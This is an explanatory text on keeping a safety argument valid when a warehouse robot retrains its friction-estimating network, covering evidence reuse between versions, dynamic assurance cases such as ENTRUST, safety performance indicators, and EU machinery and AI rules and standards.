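The warehouse robot's safety argument covers version 12 of its friction network. Goal 3 of that argument claims that the true μ is below the robot's lower bound in at most 1% of hard stops. If the robot retrains the network on a month of new stops and switches to version 13, Goal 3 no longer has any evidence, because the 299 test stops without a violation were made with version 12. Version 13 may be more accurate on average but overestimate friction on a floor where version 12 was right.

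Engineers also have to check the rest of the argument, because some parts depend on the network indirectly. If version 13 outputs higher estimates, the robot drives faster and may have to brake hard more than ten times an hour, so the driving logs that support Goal 2 are out of date. The scanner's reliability (Goal 4) does not depend on the network as long as the protective distance stays at 1.7 m. For the independence of the scanner and the friction bound (Goal 5), engineers only have to confirm that the update has not added an input that both share.

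The switch from one version to the next can be hazardous too. Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015) stress in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* that a system's required properties must hold before, during and after an adaptation. The warehouse robot, for example, should not replace its friction network while it is stopping.

### Carrying evidence over to a new version

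Engineers can approve a range of changes in advance by showing, before deployment, that the robot is safe anywhere within that range. The robot can then change freely inside it. For example, it might keep version 12 running beside every later version and always use the lower of the two bounds on μ. This combined bound is wrong only when version 12's bound is also wrong, so it cannot fail more often than version 12's would in the same stops. The evidence for Goal 3 therefore stays valid without new tests. The drawback is that the robot can never drive faster than version 12 would allow. US law has allowed a similar approach for medical devices since the end of 2022, letting the regulator approve a plan for future software changes together with the device.

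Another way is to prove that the new network stays close to the old one. Suppose the network's estimate is a sum of fixed features φ_i, each between −1 and 1, multiplied by coefficients a_i, and the update changes only the coefficients. The estimate can then rise by at most

Σ |a_i(new) − a_i(old)|.

If three coefficients change by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01, the limit is 0.04. Version 12 needed a margin of 0.12 for 99% coverage, so a margin of 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16 is enough for version 13. An estimate of 0.40 now gives a lower bound of 0.24 instead of 0.28, and the robot must slow from 1.8 to 1.68 m/s to stop within 0.6 m. For a large network in which every layer has changed, verification tools can calculate a similar limit, but it is often too loose to be useful.

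Engineers can also compare the two versions statistically, which needs recordings but no braking. Suppose they run both on 299 independent recordings that represent the situations in which the robot brakes hard, and version 13 never gives a higher bound than version 12. They can then claim with 95% confidence that version 13 gives a higher bound in at most 1% of such situations. Version 12's bound is wrong in at most 1%, so version 13's is wrong in at most 2%. Each 1% claim has a 5% chance of being mistaken, so confidence in the 2% total is at least 90%. To keep the total at 1%, they could show a rate of at most 0.5% for each part, using 598 test stops of version 12 and 598 recordings.

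All of these methods show that the new version is about as good as the old one, which helps only if the old one was good enough. If the robot retrained because new tyres had made version 12 wrong, the evidence for version 12 was already invalid before the update, and engineers have to test again. At ten hard stops an hour, the 299 stops needed for a test take about 30 hours. A robot that retrains every night makes at most 240 stops between versions, so it would never finish the test. Replaying stored stops is faster where they are still valid. Otherwise, engineers can allow nightly updates only if they make the robot more cautious, and fully test any version that would let it drive faster before the robot uses it.

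### Arguments that software completes at run time

If a robot adapts several times an hour, nobody can rewrite its safety argument by hand each time. A dynamic assurance case is a safety argument that software updates while the robot runs. Cheng and colleagues point out that many variables left open during development have known values in operation, so software checking the system at run time has far fewer situations to examine.

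Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues developed the best-known method, ENTRUST, in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017). Engineers start from an assurance case template in Goal Structuring Notation, with placeholders for evidence. They fill in the evidence they have before deployment, and the system's controller fills in the rest after each adaptation.

Their main example is an underwater vehicle that measures a property of the sea, such as salinity, with three sensors. The controller can switch each sensor on or off and change the vehicle's speed. The argument combines evidence from both stages:

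| Claim | Evidence | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| The software that runs the controller works correctly | Test suite, reusable for other systems | Before deployment |
| The controller never gets stuck | Model checker UPPAAL | Before deployment |
| The vehicle stops if the controller finds no suitable configuration within 2 s | Model checker UPPAAL | Before deployment |
| The vehicle takes at least 20 accurate measurements per 10 m | Model checker PRISM | After each change |
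| The sensors use at most 120 J per 10 m | Model checker PRISM | After each change |
| No other configuration that meets both limits costs less | Model checker PRISM | After each change |

The cost in the last row is a weighted sum of the energy used and the time taken. In one simulated test, the vehicle was travelling at 2.8 m/s with sensors 2 and 3 on when sensor 3 slowed from four measurements a second to one. If the vehicle had kept the same speed and sensors, it would have taken only 13 measurements per 10 m. The controller put the new rate into its model and checked all 147 combinations of seven sensor settings and 21 speeds. It chose sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 m/s, attached the PRISM results to the last three claims and stored the completed argument.

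If no configuration meets the requirements, the claims are no longer supported and the vehicle stops. The controller stores the results that show why, and the vehicle waits until its sensors recover or an operator gives new instructions. It briefly switches on degraded sensors from time to time to check whether they have recovered. Because the controller keeps earlier versions of the argument, an auditor can see what justified each configuration. In systems with human supervision, an operator can also read the new version before approving a major change.

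The second example is a currency-trading system that chooses between two suppliers for each of six online services. This gives 64 configurations, and if none is suitable, the system skips the trade. Checking all configurations took less than 1.5 s for the vehicle and less than 2 s for the trading system. Both systems have a 2 s limit for finding a configuration, so the check is barely fast enough for the trading system. The checking time grows exponentially with the size of the system, so this version of ENTRUST suits systems with at most a few hundred configurations.

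In the tests, the controller found a suitable configuration whenever one existed. But Calinescu and colleagues simulated all the changes and assumed that the vehicle and its requirements were otherwise correct. They also judged the quality of the arguments themselves, and no regulator has assessed those arguments.

ENTRUST was also not designed for systems that retrain a network. Its controller chooses among configurations that engineers have described in a model, and only some of the model's numbers are unknown before deployment. In the warehouse, the controller could check which speed caps let the robot stop within 0.6 m at the current μ, but it would take μ from the friction network. Its safety argument for the polished floor in aisle 7 would therefore be complete and up to date but use the network's wrong friction value.

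More recent work on robots has focused on monitors, which can provide evidence for such arguments. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for catching space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for it, such as avoiding collisions and choosing a valid place to grip. Run-time monitors detected faults that the engineers had deliberately inserted. Tests on physical hardware also showed that the hardware could not meet some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation. An argument that relies on simulation after each adaptation could contain the same error. In another case study, set in a simulated warehouse, a monitor checked the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker.

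Other researchers work on updating the safety argument itself. For example, Herd and Heinemann's method for the traffic-cone detector revises the confidence in a claim during operation. But as of October 2026, there appears to be no published case of a physical robot that retrains a safety-relevant network, completes its own safety argument and returns to work on that basis. Farrell and colleagues still describe the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved.

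### Monitoring the assumptions in service

A safety argument can also become invalid without any change to the robot, for example because the roof starts to leak. Engineers therefore need measurements that show when a claim or assumption has stopped being true. UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, calls these measurements safety performance indicators. Each indicator has a metric and a threshold, and is tied to a particular claim in the argument. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false or no longer has enough support, even if nobody has been hurt. Deliveries per hour is not a safety performance indicator, because no safety claim depends on it.

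For Goal 3, the metric could be the number of violations in the robot's last 473 hard stops, which is about two days of continuous driving. A violation is a hard stop in which the accelerometer shows less friction than the robot's lower bound. The threshold is two, because engineers can have at most one violation in 473 independent stops and still claim with 95% confidence that the bound is wrong in at most 1% of stops.

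The robot should start responding before the threshold is reached. After one violation, it limits its speed in that aisle to 1.08 m/s, which is slow enough even for an oily floor. After a second, it applies this limit wherever people walk, marks Goal 3 as unsupported and alerts the engineers. It returns to 1.8 m/s only after the engineers have found the cause and the network has passed a new test.

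If the bound starts to fail in 5% of hard stops, the second violation comes after 40 stops on average, or four hours. A lower threshold would react faster but cause more false alarms. Even with a threshold of two, a good network whose bound fails in 0.1% of stops has about an 8% chance of triggering the alarm in any set of 473 stops.

An indicator for an assumption can give an earlier warning. With the earlier error rates of 0.1% on dry floors and 5% on wet ones, and a share w of hard stops on wet floors, the friction bound is wrong in 1% of hard stops overall when

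0.1% × (1 − w) + 5% × w = 1%,

which gives w = 18%. If the roof leaks and the share rises above 18%, the robot can slow down before any bound has failed.

Neither indicator would detect the polished floor if the robot only brakes gently there, because zero violations is evidence of safety only if the robot has made hard stops. The argument therefore also needs a minimum number of hard stops in each aisle, such as one test brake per shift. When version 13 replaces version 12, the violation count has to restart unless engineers have carried the evidence over, because the earlier stops tested the old network.

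### What European law requires

As of October 2026, Directive 2006/42/EC still sets the safety rules for new machinery in the EU. The RoboSAPIENS researchers claimed when presenting their project that one of the directive's requirements makes it illegal to use any robot with a learned element in its control system. They considered this too strict and wanted to show that engineers can sometimes provide the necessary evidence.

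The Directive's text does not support such a broad claim, because it mentions neither machine learning nor artificial intelligence. The closest provision, section 1.2.1 of Annex I, says that a machine's parameters must not change in an uncontrolled way where this may lead to a hazardous situation. This does not rule out a network that engineers train in the factory and then freeze, because the network does not change in operation. It also allows a network to retrain itself if the change is controlled or cannot create a hazard. The same section says that a software fault must not lead to a hazardous situation. This requirement does not ban learning, although it is hard to show that a neural network with a safety function meets it.

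From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Directive. Its strictest approval procedure applies to safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". When manufacturers build such a system into a machine instead of selling it separately, the procedure applies to the system but not to the rest of the machine. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, an independent third party must assess these products.

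Whether the friction network falls under this procedure depends on what the robot uses it for. If the network sets the scanner's protective distance, it performs part of a safety function. If the distance is fixed at 1.7 m, the manufacturer could argue that the network only helps the robot deliver faster. An assessor might disagree, since the safety argument also relies on the network's friction bound. The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that stops learning once it leaves the factory.

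For machines that do evolve, the regulation sets several requirements:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour, as far as they are foreseeable when it goes on sale.
- The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules where this could lead to a hazardous situation. This applies during learning too.
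- The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.
- It must record data on the safety-related decisions of its software and keep them for a year. A log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale must be available for five years.

These rules suit a range of changes approved in advance much better than open-ended learning. Under the first method above, version 13 can only lower the friction bound, so the manufacturer can show that no update makes the robot drive faster. If version 13 may also raise the bound, the manufacturer has to show that this cannot lead to a hazardous situation. Read literally, this requirement is stricter than allowing a 1% error rate. But under the regulation, if the state of the art does not allow manufacturers to meet an objective fully, they must come as close to it as possible.

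An update can also count as a "substantial modification", which makes whoever carries it out responsible as a manufacturer. The change must be one that the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and it must create a hazard or increase a risk in a way that requires new guards, new protective devices or measures for stability or strength. A warehouse operator who retrains the network without the manufacturer's approval and makes the robot more dangerous might therefore not be responsible as a manufacturer if a lower speed limit would solve the problem.

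The regulation does not cover seagoing vessels, so it does not apply to the navigation software of the research ship *Gunnerus*. It also excludes machinery built specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories, an exclusion that may cover some of the RoboSAPIENS demonstrations.

### How the AI Act treats machinery

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added a second set of rules for robots with learned safety components. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, largely removes this overlap. It moves machinery to a list of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI systems to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. The requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on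 matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a guide from the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, describes the aim as reorganising the obligations rather than removing them. According to the guide, the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Robots sold between January 2027 and the date the new requirements apply must already meet the Machinery Regulation's own rules on learning.

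The Commission must carry over a rule in Article 15 of the AI Act that requires developers of systems that continue to learn after sale to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This rule is directly relevant to the polished floor because a friction network that trains on its own estimates creates such a loop. Another useful rule is that, under Article 43, changes the developer specified in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The Commission does not have to carry it over, but the Machinery Regulation's exemption for planned changes has a similar effect.

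The July amendments also change the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. According to the introduction to the amendments, systems intended only to optimise performance do not have a safety function. Even if the manufacturer describes the friction network as a way to speed up deliveries, it could still qualify because its failure may put people at risk.

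### What the standards cover

Laws set goals, and technical standards describe ways to meet them. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, may be a greater obstacle to self-adaptation than the Directive. Its 2010 edition marks both dynamic reconfiguration and the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults as "not recommended" for all but the lowest of its four safety levels. Engineers who use either technique anyway have to justify the decision.

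The newer documents address parts of the problem:

- ISO 10218:2025, in two parts, covers industrial robots and the installations around them. It replaced the 2011 edition and adds requirements on cybersecurity, but it appears to have no specific requirements for functions that learn. For a driverless warehouse vehicle, the main standard is ISO 3691-4.
- ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, deals with artificial intelligence in safety functions. It separates AI technologies that existing safety standards can handle from those that need additional methods and those for which nobody has yet identified sufficient methods. As a technical report, it gives information and sets no requirements.
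- TS 22440, its planned successor, is a technical specification in three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. It was still a draft in 2025.
- IEC TS 62998 covers safety-related sensors that protect people, including systems that combine several sensors. Its first part dates from 2019, and a later part deals with sensor technologies and algorithms. It allows for sensors that report how reliable a measurement is, much as the friction network reports a margin. But it relies on the manufacturer to specify what the sensor can do, which is difficult if the sensor's software keeps learning.

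No published standard appears to specify how much evidence from the previous version can be reused for a retrained network, or how many new tests the network needs before a robot may use it near people. EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that no harmonised standards on AI were available under the Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers that follow harmonised standards are legally presumed to comply. Until such standards for AI are available under the regulation, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act where those cover the same requirements. The manufacturer and the assessor will probably have to agree between themselves on the number of test stops for the step from version 12 to version 13.
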